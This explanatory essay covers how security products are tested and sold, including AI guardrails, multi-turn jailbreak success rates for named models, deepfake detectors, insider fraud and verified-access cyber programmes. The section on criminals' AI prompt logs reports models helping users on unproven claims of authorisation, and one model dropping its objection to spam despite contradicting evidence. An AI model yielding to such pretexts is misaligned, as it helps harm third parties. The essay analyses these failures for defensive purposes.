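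### Why an accurate detector can be mostly wrong

Even an accurate performance figure can mislead. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. A company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
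| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The detector raises about 10,094 alarms, of which 95, fewer than one in a hundred, are real. If an employee spends a minute on each alarm, the company will pay for 168 hours of work to find 95 malicious requests. If the detector automatically blocks every request it flags, it will block 9,999 harmless ones.

The vendor could truthfully advertise that the detector is right 99% of the time, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time and catch nobody. Harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to one, so wrongly flagging 1% of them produces about 10,000 false alarms for every 100 malicious requests. Catching all 100 would barely increase the share of alarms that are real, while reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share to about half.

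The detector is still useful because a flagged request is about 94 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random, and a reviewer has 10,094 requests to examine instead of a million. But the 95% detection rate overstates the protection if attackers keep trying after they fail. If every new attempt had the same 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 14 times would be more likely than not to succeed.

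New York's police tested Evolv's weapons scanners in the subway in the summer of 2024. The 2,749 scans found 12 knives and no guns, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The scanners also gave 118 false alarms, which the police reported as a rate of 4.29%. An article from Roosevelt House, a public policy institute in New York, used the same results to give a "false positive rate of 90%".

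Both calculations are correct. The police divided the false alarms by all scans, which gives the share of travellers who set off the scanner falsely. The article divided them by the 130 alarms, which gives the chance that an alarm was false. The article's figure of 90% may still be too low, because the police would not say whether the 12 knives were illegal or just pocket knives that passengers are allowed to carry. The results also can't show how many weapons the scanners missed, since nobody knows how many passengers were carrying weapons.

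A school district in Dorchester County, Maryland, had a much higher alarm rate. Cera and Koppelman report in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* that its Evolv scanners raised 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans over seven months, a rate of about 23%. Staff verified 123 weapons, or roughly one for every 272 alerts. Staff and students were frustrated when laptops and school supplies set off the scanners, but administrators still defended the system. Their defense may be reasonable, because searching a bag takes little time and a weapon in a school can kill someone.

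A false alarm can have much worse consequences than a bag search. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable* (Eberhart, 2026) reports that four students are suing Omnilert and local officials after the company's software mistook a bag of chips at a Baltimore County high school for a gun and armed police responded. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), published the same month, describes a school that switched off a different system because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. Buyers need to know how many false alarms to expect and what will happen after each one.

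### How vendors test guardrails

Schulhoff thinks the market for guardrails works badly from the first sales call. In an example he calls somewhat speculative, a company's head of security hears about jailbreaks and contacts a vendor. The vendor runs an automated red-teaming tool, which gets the company's AI model to produce hate speech or bad advice. The vendor then offers a guardrail that supposedly catches almost all such attacks, and the alarmed customer signs a large contract.

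A vendor's demonstration that a customer's model can be broken is genuine, but it does not help the customer choose a product. Schulhoff says automated tools can find thousands of failures in any current language model, so the test is certain to find some. The failures show that the model needs protection, but not that the vendor's guardrail will provide it. Schulhoff expects the same tool would break the guardrail too.

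Some vendors say their guardrails catch 99% of attacks, but a guardrail's security depends on how easily attackers can find a prompt that gets past it. Schulhoff objects to the vendors' claim because the number of possible prompts has about a million digits, so nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them. This objection is not strong by itself, because a huge number of possibilities can also make a working prompt hard to find, just as it makes a good password hard to guess.

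Vendors' tests can overstate how well a guardrail works, because they usually rely on a fixed set of known attacks that people wrote to beat other systems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) beat 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The success rate was above 90% for most of them, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

Schulhoff concludes that guardrails "don't work" and probably make their buyers overconfident. The first claim is too sweeping, since a defence that a skilled attacker can beat may still stop other people, and some defences are much stronger than others. But guardrails could plausibly make buyers overconfident even if they stop some attacks. A company that believes a guardrail stops 99% of attacks may give an AI agent access to customer records that it would otherwise withhold.

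Schulhoff also thinks many companies are buying protection they do not need. A chatbot without access to private data can do little harm that its users could not do with another public model. The danger is greater when an agent reads messages from strangers and can act on them. For such agents, he recommends ordinary security measures, such as limiting what the agent is allowed to do. An assistant that only summarises emails, for example, does not need permission to send them. He does consider monitoring and compliance products useful.

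### One prompt or a whole conversation

Test results also depend on how long the tester keeps trying. In May 2026 the network company Cisco tested 15 AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with single-turn attacks, which consist of one prompt, and multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can continue the conversation. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn attacks* (2026) reports that single-turn attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, depending on the model, and multi-turn attacks between 7.9% and 88.3%.

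| Model | Single-turn attacks that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| xAI Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast were about equally easy to attack in the single-turn tests, but in the multi-turn tests Nova did best of all 15 models and Grok had the highest rate of successful attacks. A buyer who saw only the single-turn results would miss this difference. The buyer would also need to know which settings the testers had used, because switching on Grok's reasoning mode reduced its multi-turn rate to 43.5%.

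Oddly, Nova did better when attackers had more chances. The two tests used different attacks, so subtracting one rate from the other does not isolate the effect of a longer conversation. The comparison still shows the risk of choosing a model by a single score. Cisco's researchers suggest that buyers examine any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, as they do for eight of the 15 models.

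According to SiliconANGLE, the EU's AI Act and NIST's guidance call for testing against attacks but do not specify how many turns a test should include. Two vendors could therefore both say they had tested their models, even if only one had let the attacker send more than one message.

### What Evolv told its customers

Certification is supposed to help buyers who cannot judge a product for themselves. In its case against Evolv, the FTC alleged that the company had misled customers about both an outside test and the scanners' performance.

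Evolv advertised a report by a sports-security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi as validation by a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the FTC's allegations that Evolv helped design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. Evolv (2024) had already denied changing the results. It said that every manufacturer paid to take part and that serious prospective customers could read the full report.

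No court ruled on whether the FTC's allegations were true. In the order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which a judge signed that December, Evolv neither admitted nor denied them, but agreed to stop making claims about detection, false alarms, speed or labour costs without reliable evidence. The order defines this as evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, by methods their profession accepts, which is roughly what a buyer in a lemons market lacks.

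The order also let some schools cancel their contracts, but not those that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they had been able to judge for themselves. Evolv said the customers who could cancel accounted for about 4% of its recurring revenue.

Most of the school officials whom Cera and Koppelman interviewed or quoted intended to stay with Evolv. The company's sales also kept growing, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports that it added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026. Evolv's customers may have good reasons. One security director liked that the scanner shows where on the body an object is, whereas a metal detector only beeps. Another had police officers carry "every weapon imaginable" through the machines before he relied on them.

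Other evidence of success is harder to interpret. In Prince William County, Virginia, schools found no guns in their first year with the scanners, and they found 72% fewer other weapons. A school board member took this as a sign of a good investment, but students may have stopped bringing weapons or the scanners may have missed them. Evolv counted the 400,000 weapons its scanners found in 2023 as evidence that they work. If finding fewer weapons and finding more both count as success, a buyer cannot tell from these figures if the product has failed.

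Buyers also need to compare a product with its cheaper alternatives. The digital-rights group EFF says Evolv's scanners cost about five times as much as ordinary metal detectors. In a complaint quoted by EFF, the FTC called the difference between a "weapons detection" system and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction" because Evolv's scanners detect only metal. Even if the scanners find most guns, a school may be paying mainly for shorter queues.

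### The vendors' reply

Evolv replied to its critics that no security system stops every threat. It described its scanners as one part of "layered security", which combines technology with people and procedures. More sensitive settings can slow the queue, and each customer decides which settings to use. Evolv later stated in the small print of a school brochure (2025) that detection and false alarm rates may vary with those settings.

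Partial protection can be well worth buying. If one layer misses 10% of attacks and a second, independent layer misses 10% of those, only 1% get past both. But if the attacks that get past the first layer also get past the second, 10% still get through. People can also fail, as at a school in Pittsburgh where a scanner flagged a student's gun but staff did not confiscate it.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who expects perfect security, but it doesn't answer the FTC's objection that Evolv had advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons. Buyers also still face the problem Akerlof described, because they need to know how much protection a layer adds before they can decide what to pay for it.

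### What the critics sell

Critics of security products often have something to sell too. Schulhoff discloses that he runs courses on AI security and offers private red-teaming and advice. His article tells companies to hire someone who understands the subject and recommends his own course for training their staff. He also co-wrote the study of 12 defences. In February 2026 he corrected the article, admitting that he had mischaracterised a defence called CaMeL and that the attack he described does not work against it.

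Gray Swan's *7 Deadly Signs of AI Security Snake Oil* (2026) mocks rival vendors for selling fear and then an antidote, but ends by recommending Gray Swan's own testing platform and attack tool. Cisco's researchers concluded that companies need protection outside the model, which Cisco sells. Financial interests also affect the debate about Evolv. Evolv accused investors betting against its shares of spreading misinformation, while an investment fund affiliated with Cera and Koppelman's publisher owned Evolv shares.

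These interests are a reason to check the critics' evidence, but not to dismiss it. Gray Swan sensibly advises buyers to distrust a vendor who never asks what the buyer's AI agent can do or what data it can see. Cisco's results are for named models, so competitors can test and dispute them. When a vendor advertises a 99% detection rate without describing the attacks used in testing, neither customers nor competitors can check the claim.

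## Fraud by impersonation and by insiders

Critics say security products help least when an attacker deceives a person or already works for the organisation. Two good test cases for this claim are criminals who pose as an executive on a video call and workers who get a job under a false name.

### The Arup call

In January 2024 the London-based engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to fraudsters who imitated its chief financial officer (CFO). In mid-January a finance employee in the Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the CFO in Britain. The message called for a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. The employee suspected phishing, in which a criminal poses as someone familiar to obtain money or passwords.

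At this stage, neither a fake-video detector nor a payment limit could have helped, because there was no video and nobody had tried to pay. If Arup's executives had signed their messages digitally, the employee's mail program could have warned him that this one had no valid signature. The warning would have worked only if staff knew that genuine requests always carried one. A call-back would have been simpler. The employee would have called the CFO at the number in the company directory, not one given in the message, and asked whether the request was real. The real CFO would have said no before any money moved.

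The employee joined a video call. Police said the fraudsters had used video and audio from YouTube to impersonate everyone else on it (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). He dismissed his doubts because the participants looked and sounded like colleagues, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam*. The Standard reports that the "CFO" was a computer-generated video, which mostly gave instructions before the meeting ended in a hurry.

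A detector might have raised an alarm during this call. A signed-identity system, which labels people as staff only if they sign in with a company account, would probably have shown that the callers were outsiders. Dezeen reports that Arup said the fraud had not compromised its internal systems, so the fraudsters probably had no staff account. But outsiders often join business meetings, and an employee who recognises the CFO's face may not look at the label.

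After the case, a Hong Kong police inspector suggested asking people on video calls to move their heads or answer questions, according to The Decoder. A video prepared in advance would fail this test, but software that alters a face live might pass it. Junior employees may also hesitate to ask the CFO to turn sideways. They can call back after the meeting without confronting anyone.

Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. A payment limit would have been most useful at this stage, because it works even when the employee is completely convinced. If one person could have sent no more than HK$10 million a week without a second approval, the fraudsters would have got a twentieth of the money, unless they also deceived the second approver.

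The fraudsters might also have deceived a second approver. The Standard reports that other employees were told to attend the meeting, and that the fraudsters also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to convince staff in Hong Kong. Bybit's signers all approved a theft because they saw the same false screen, and two finance employees who had attended the same false meeting could make the same mistake. The second approver would need to make a separate call-back, and a compulsory delay before the first payment to a new account would allow time for it.

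The employee discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters, according to Dezeen. This was in effect a call-back, but the money had already gone. If he had called back after the first transfer, he could have prevented the other 14.

This employee had doubted the first message, but he needed a rule that required him to check the request by phone. If every payment to a new account requires a call-back, an employee can make the call without accusing the boss, and a request for secrecy is no reason to skip it. Such a rule can still fail if someone has altered the phone numbers in the directory, or if managers let staff ignore it when a payment is urgent.

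### How detectors perform outside the laboratory

Researchers often test detectors on fakes that they made themselves. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead tested commercial detection tools on political images and videos that people had shared on social media between 2018 and September 2025. They used only the 232 images and 173 videos that the media or fact-checkers had verified as fake or genuine, and they took the tools' verdicts at face value, as an ordinary user would.

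The most accurate image tool, from Reality Defender, was right 93.5% of the time. But 86.2% of the images were fake, so calling every image fake would have been right that often. None of the three commercial video tools did as well as calling everything fake.

| Method | Correct verdicts on videos | Fakes passed as genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Incode (rejected some videos) | 77.3% | 10.5% |
| AI or Not | 75.1% | 17.0% |
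| Hive Moderation | 44.5% | 66.0% |
| Calling every video fake | 81.5% | 0% |

The crude rule is useless in practice because it would flag every genuine video as fake. But the tools also flagged many genuine videos. The figures for AI or Not imply that it flagged 19 of the 32.

Hive Moderation did poorly partly because of its settings. A detector gives each video a score, and the user or the vendor chooses the cut-off above which a video counts as fake. Researchers therefore also measure the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine video. Guessing gives 50%. Hive had the highest AUC of the three, at 78%, so a different cut-off would have improved its verdicts. But to find a good cut-off, a buyer needs recent videos already known to be real or fake.

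One vendor's test of its own deepfake detector shows that reducing false alarms can mean missing many more fakes. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested their company BitMind's detector on 814 clips from *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025), a collection of fakes that circulated in 2024. At its default setting, the detector caught 58% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 14% of the genuine clips. When they limited it to flagging 1% of genuine clips, it caught 24% of the fakes. A company that holds thousands of honest meetings for every fraudulent one would need something like the stricter setting, because at the default nearly all its alarms would be false.

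Regular retraining improves detection. Miyachi and Uys compared three versions of their video detector on fakes from recent generators. The AUC rose from 86.4% for the November 2025 version to 93.6% for the April 2026 version. The later versions had trained on other fakes from the same generators, so the gain shows how quickly the company can catch up with a new generator, but not how well the detector handles one it hasn't trained on. Buyers are therefore paying for regular updates as well as the detector.

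Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (*DF26*, 2026) made 2,420 fake videos of people speaking, using seven recent generators. They used the videos to test nine published detectors trained on a collection of fakes from 2019. The best had an AUC of 69.7%, and several were close to 50%, which is equivalent to guessing. When they retrained the best detector on videos from a single newer generator, its AUC rose above 93% for three of the four commercial generators. Retraining it on videos from either of two other generators brought little or no overall improvement.

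People did no better. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, recognised only 52.6% of the fakes and called 24% of the genuine videos fake. They had less to go on than Arup's employee, because the clips were silent and lasted five seconds, but unlike him they knew that some of the videos were fake. They called only about a quarter of one generator's videos fake, roughly the same share as for genuine videos, while three of the detectors had AUCs of around 80% for that generator. A detector can therefore add to human judgement, even if neither is reliable alone.

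Most of this evidence comes from finished clips, whereas Arup's employee was in a meeting. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) examined 13 widely cited benchmarks and found that none tested detection during a live call or stream. Most focused on videos of public figures. Voice detection has a similar gap. *SENTRY* (2026) describes existing tools as built to analyse recordings after the event. Reality Defender's detector for live calls is an exception, but buyers have little independent evidence of how well such products work.

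Detectors are more likely to work against large-scale fraud. Shuman Ghosemajumder, whose company Reken is developing products against AI-based fraud, explains why in InfoQ's *GenAI Security*. A criminal who simulates a million customers has to make them all look different and natural. Defenders who find one pattern the fakes share can expose all of them. The fraudsters who attacked Arup had to convince only one employee, so they left far fewer examples in which to find a pattern.

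### What a signature on a file proves

Content provenance relies on signatures rather than on spotting flaws in a fake, so better fakes do not weaken it. But a valid signature shows only which key signed a file, not that the content is true or that the signer is honest.

If someone points a signing camera at a screen playing a fake, the camera will sign a genuine recording of the fake. A fraudster could also replay a signed clip of the CFO approving a different payment a year earlier. The signature would still be valid, and only someone who checked the date would notice.

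Signing every public video of Arup's CFO would not have prevented the fraud, because the fraudsters could still have copied his face and voice from them. Their fake video would have lacked his signature, but that would have warned the employee only if he expected one. Lin and colleagues warn that labels can also mislead users, who may come to assume that unlabelled content is trustworthy.

Signatures are more useful inside a company, because the company can make them compulsory. If the payment system rejects any instruction without the CFO's signature, an impostor who can imitate the CFO on video still needs his signing key. The employee then doesn't have to judge whether the video is real. But the system would still accept a fraudulent instruction that the CFO had signed himself.

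### Remote workers with false identities

North Korea places thousands of IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or invented identities, to earn money for its government. The FBI warns in *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) that no single sign can reliably identify them. The workers pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews, confirm false identities, take urine tests, give fingerprints, and keep company laptops running in their homes.

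These helpers defeat many of the checks that might have stopped the fraud at Arup. A fake-video detector finds nothing wrong with the face at the interview, because it belongs to a real person. A call-back reaches the helper, who confirms the story. Once the company hires the worker, it issues a genuine account and laptop, so every later login is valid. A signed-identity system will correctly report that the account belongs to the employee the company thinks it hired.

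The problem extends beyond American companies and programming jobs. *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (Park, 2026) reported in October 2026 the first such case that South Korean authorities had disclosed. A private company had hired the suspect the year before, and he had reportedly done development work for it. In 2026 the security company Huntress investigated five suspected North Korean workers whose jobs included sales, marketing and healthcare, according to IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026).

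Huntress found its suspects by combining weak clues. Two employees of the same company had submitted photographs of Chinese identity cards, and the damage on the backs was identical because both photographs showed the same card. Computer logs recorded the use of a device for operating a computer remotely. In the healthcare case, three employees had connected through services that hide a user's location, and their activity peaked at 9 a.m. Pyongyang time.

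None of the clues from the logs would prove much alone. Many honest employees hide their location for privacy, and 9 a.m. in Pyongyang is also 9 a.m. in Seoul and Tokyo. Software had kept six months of logs, but a person needed a reason to read them, and the investigation into the healthcare employees began because an Australian partner grew suspicious of them.

The FBI recommends "identity in depth", which means repeating checks and limiting access throughout a person's employment instead of relying on one check at hiring. This makes the fraud harder, because the helper has to keep appearing and the worker has to keep avoiding mistakes. It also limits what a successful impostor can steal. However, it subjects every employee to more checks and monitoring, so the company may lose some of their goodwill.

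Even perfect identity checks would catch only people who lie about who they are. An employee who gives a real name and address can still copy the customer list. The company can restrict who may open the list and record who does, but someone has to be able to open it.

### Whether training works better

If security products don't reliably stop deception, a company might instead train its staff to recognise it. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually careful test of such training. Each month for eight months, the University of California San Diego's health system sent a simulated phishing email to each of 19,789 employees. Employees failed if they clicked the link in the email.

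The health system randomly assigned employees to five groups of roughly 3,950 people. Employees in four of the groups saw a training page whenever they failed. The page gave general advice or advice about the email they had just received, as either plain text or an interactive exercise. The control group saw only an error message. Without a control group, a fall in clicks might mean only that the later emails were less convincing.

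Training reduced the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, or about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 emails. Trained employees had 9.5% lower odds of failing, after adjusting for differences between the emails. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56% of all employees had failed at least once.

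The hospital's compulsory annual security course did not seem to help either. Employees who had just taken it failed about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. This comparison was not randomised, and it could miss a benefit that lasts more than a year.

One reason for the weak results is that few employees studied the material. They completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of later failing than those who received one but didn't finish it. They may have learned something, or they may have been more careful to begin with.

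Earlier field studies disagree about this kind of training. Several found that it helped, but those that Ho and colleagues discuss lacked a randomised control group. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) found that voluntary training after a failed test did not help and may have made employees more likely to fail again. Lain and Jost (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, found a benefit but attributed it to the regular reminder that phishing exists, not to the lessons. If they are right, a short reminder might help as much as a course.

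This kind of training does badly by the standard that critics apply to detectors. A vendor would struggle to justify the price of a filter with the same effect. An attacker who can email 1,000 employees needs only one to click, so 17 fewer clicks will rarely stop the attack.

The trial tested whether people notice a deceptive email, not whether they follow a payment procedure. A call-back rule applies to convincing requests as well as suspicious ones, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the deception. But staff may not follow it. One case like Arup's can show that a call-back would have worked, but not how often busy employees would make one. A company could measure that with a similar trial, by sending finance staff simulated payment requests and counting how many they confirm by phone before paying.

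### What products and procedures can each do

AI security products work best when they can check a fact without judging anyone's character. They can reject an unsigned payment instruction, stop a transfer above a limit, or detect that two job applicants have submitted the same identity card. They can also look for patterns across millions of calls, which no human team could do. A fake-video detector is less dependable, but it may be worth having to prompt a further check. It becomes dangerous if staff treat the lack of an alert as proof that a caller is genuine.

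Procedures are better suited to stopping a single, carefully prepared deception. One call-back would probably have defeated the Arup fraud, however realistic the video was. The case is therefore evidence against the view that only trust or good character can protect people from deceivers. It is also evidence against buying a detector first, since a cheaper measure would have worked at every stage, including before the video call. It is often best to combine procedures with software. Managers can require two independent approvals for large payments, and software can block any that lack both.

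Neither products nor procedures can show whether a correctly identified person with proper authority is honest. Suppose Arup's real CFO had wanted to steal the money. His face on the call would have been genuine, his signature would have been valid, and he would have answered the call-back himself. A payment limit that required a second approver would have stopped him only if that approver had been willing to refuse the CFO.

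## AI requests whose harm depends on who is asking

Suppose someone gives an AI model a web address and asks it to test the server there for weaknesses. The test is routine and lawful if the user owns the server, but in many countries it is a crime if the user is a stranger without permission. Both users could word the request identically. A request like this, legitimate from one person and harmful from another, is called a dual-use request.

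A guardrail that reads only the text has to treat both users alike. Suppose 10,000 people send this request and 100 of them are criminals. The guardrail can refuse everyone, which turns away 9,900 honest owners, or help everyone, including the criminals. More training can reduce a classifier's ordinary mistakes, but it can't solve this problem, because both groups send the same text.

### Why safety depends on more than the model

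The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. In their example, a phishing email can read like any other message about an urgent deadline, because the harmful part is the web page or attachment that the recipient opens. The model that writes the email has no access to either. A developer who wanted a model to refuse all phishing emails would therefore have to make it refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed instead to defences such as the services that scan incoming mail.

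The argument is weaker for requests that almost nobody has a good reason to make. A developer can have a model refuse everyone who asks how to make a nerve agent, because few honest users need the answer. The argument is strongest in computer security, where defenders have to do much of what attackers do.

AI systems have also changed since 2024. An agent that works on a task for hours receives much more than one prompt, including files, addresses and the results of its own actions. This extra context can reveal that a user's story is false. But the user supplies much of it, and a dishonest user can falsify that part.

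### What criminals asked AI models to do

In August 2026 Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published a study of prompt logs from criminals and other hackers. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex log users' prompts on the users' own computers. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, some hackers accidentally exposed these logs online, and the researchers collected them.

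The models often helped users who said they owned the equipment or were taking part in an authorised exercise, without requiring proof. In one case, a model objected that a bulk mailing was going to people who had never signed up with the sender. The model dropped its objection when the operator said the recipients were former users of the operator's website, although the operator's own files contradicted this.

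In other conversations, some models asked for a written agreement or a link to a public programme that invites testing, and one refused to attack a live website without written authorisation. Asking for proof is better than accepting a bare claim, but a written agreement is also text, and a model may be unable to tell a real one from a forgery.

Skilled users gained far more from AI than novices did. Novices produced tools that worked but did little, and they lacked the knowledge to improve them. Experienced users built systems that found new software flaws one after another. Some users fell between these groups, including one who scanned 9,180 machines and took data from 54 of them. Talos considers this user a novice-to-intermediate programmer but a more capable operator.

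These logs are not a fair sample of criminals because they come from people careless enough to expose their own files. Careful attackers, who may also be more skilled, are probably underrepresented. The logs also come largely from coding tools, which leave more traces than some other ways of using AI. Someone who gave up after the first refusal would have left few traces, which could make guardrails look weaker than they are. The study consists mainly of case descriptions, so it cannot show what share of malicious requests the models refused.

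Talos researchers sometimes could not tell who was honest either. Several users said they were testing systems for a client or looking for bug bounties. One had a detailed list of what a real client allowed, and Talos judged this user to be a legitimate researcher. In other cases, Talos could not tell whether the client was real or the user had invented one to get the model to cooperate. A model is unlikely to do better mid-conversation than specialists who can read the whole record afterwards.

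### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Developers have responded with verified access, which places fewer restrictions on users whose identity and purpose they have checked. The check gives them information that the text of a request lacks. Suppose that 90% of the 9,900 honest owners pass the check and 5% of the 100 criminals get past it. The developer can then help 8,910 owners and only five criminals, which no filter could achieve from the text alone. The other 990 owners still get a refusal, and the five criminals now have a more permissive model.

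OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code and might intend either to repair or to exploit them. Individuals could verify their identity to do higher-risk security work, and security teams could ask to join an invitation-only group with more permissive models. Automated classifiers continued to look for suspicious activity.

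In April OpenAI announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user and the level of access, a view close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. The announcement also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work, for users with the highest level of access.

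A month later, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) used two prompts to show how the access levels differed. One prompt asked for a program that demonstrates a known flaw, which defenders use to check that a repair works. GPT-5.5 refused to write it for an ordinary user but wrote it for a verified one. The other prompt asked for a test of the program on a live server, without identifying the server's owner. GPT-5.5 refused this even for the verified user, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only a smaller group could use, built what the user asked for.

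The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. In November 2026, OpenAI described the levels of access roughly as follows.

| Access | Who can get it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | Nothing; the usual safeguards apply |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, including the newest, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber |
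| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a further approval | Use of OpenAI's newest security model |

To join Blue, an individual must be an adult with a paid account, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. For organisations, an outside firm, Persona, runs a company check, and OpenAI then decides whether they are suitable. After approval, an administrator still has to enable the reduced restrictions for particular staff or projects, and nobody may pass the access on to customers.

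The top level has the most checks because its model can do the most damage. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity on its own scale of dangerous capabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, the model produced working attacks for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model released earlier in the year, produced them for 166.

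OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how much the tiers change a model's behaviour on requests for advanced offensive work. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the test requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6 Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. The test did not cover the work OpenAI designed Blue for, such as analysing malware and checking repairs, so Blue may be more useful than its score suggests. A dishonest person who had got into a Red account would have the same 95.0% of requests completed.

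### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic runs a similar scheme. Anyone can use its general models to review their own code or repair known flaws, but Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt work such as malware analysis. Professionals whose work the classifiers block can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which began with one level of access and now has three. Companies that use Anthropic's API or Enterprise plan can apply for any level. Subscribers to cheaper plans can apply for the level called Defense Access.

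Two early accounts suggest that approval could be quick for established researchers. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security practitioner, describes being blocked by Claude and receiving approval for dual-use work a few days after applying. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher who got approval within three hours of a refusal. The newsletter suggests that Anthropic was looking for public work linked to an organisation, such as published findings or conference talks. Criminals would find such a record hard to fake, but honest beginners would not have one.

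Anthropic was more restrictive with Mythos Preview, its most capable security model at the time. In April 2026 only about 40 organisations were getting access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI has since done something similar by offering GPT-6 Cyber at first only to a select group of customers.

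### What a verified identity proves

Verified access returns to trusting people and institutions. A pharmacist cannot tell from a drug whether a customer will misuse it, so the law requires a prescription from a licensed doctor. Similarly, an AI developer that cannot judge a request by its wording relies on identity documents, employers and outside firms that check companies. These become trusted components in the engineering sense, because a forged document or a careless check can let an attacker in.

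A successful identity check shows that an account belongs to a particular person or registered company. This gives the developer someone to question, exclude or report to the police, which should deter some people from misusing the model. But the check does not show what the account holder intends to do. A qualified security tester with a clean record could test a rival's server without permission, and the request would look the same as one the tester makes for honest work.

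OpenAI addresses intent mainly through rules, monitoring and promises. Customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they must make legal declarations. Customers who lie can be penalized, but only if someone discovers the lie.

Software could check some of these facts directly. Before its model tests a server, an AI developer could ask the user to place a particular code on the server's website, as certificate authorities do. A stranger would fail this check, and the owner could pass it without revealing a name. The method would not work for every task, since someone who asks for an analysis of malware has no server to put a code on. It would also fail if an attacker had already taken over the server. But it suits the server test better than a passport check does, because the legal question is whether the owner has given permission.

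Identity checks also fail when someone else uses a verified account. Talos found signs that some hackers were using stolen company accounts and access tokens, which are strings of characters that let a program use a service without a person signing in. A physical security key makes sign-ins much harder to steal but may not stop someone from using a copied token. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, programs can by default reach GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses the customer has listed, so a thief elsewhere could not use a stolen token.

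No technical control of this kind stops a willing accomplice. The people who lend their faces and documents to North Korean IT workers could do the same for someone who wants access to a more permissive AI model.

### Privacy and records of use

An identity check cannot establish intent, so developers also want to see what verified users do. Many companies don't want developers to see this, because a security team's prompts may contain unpublished flaws in its own products or evidence from a break-in. A thief who stole these records from the developer would have a list of targets. Some companies therefore pay for zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request.

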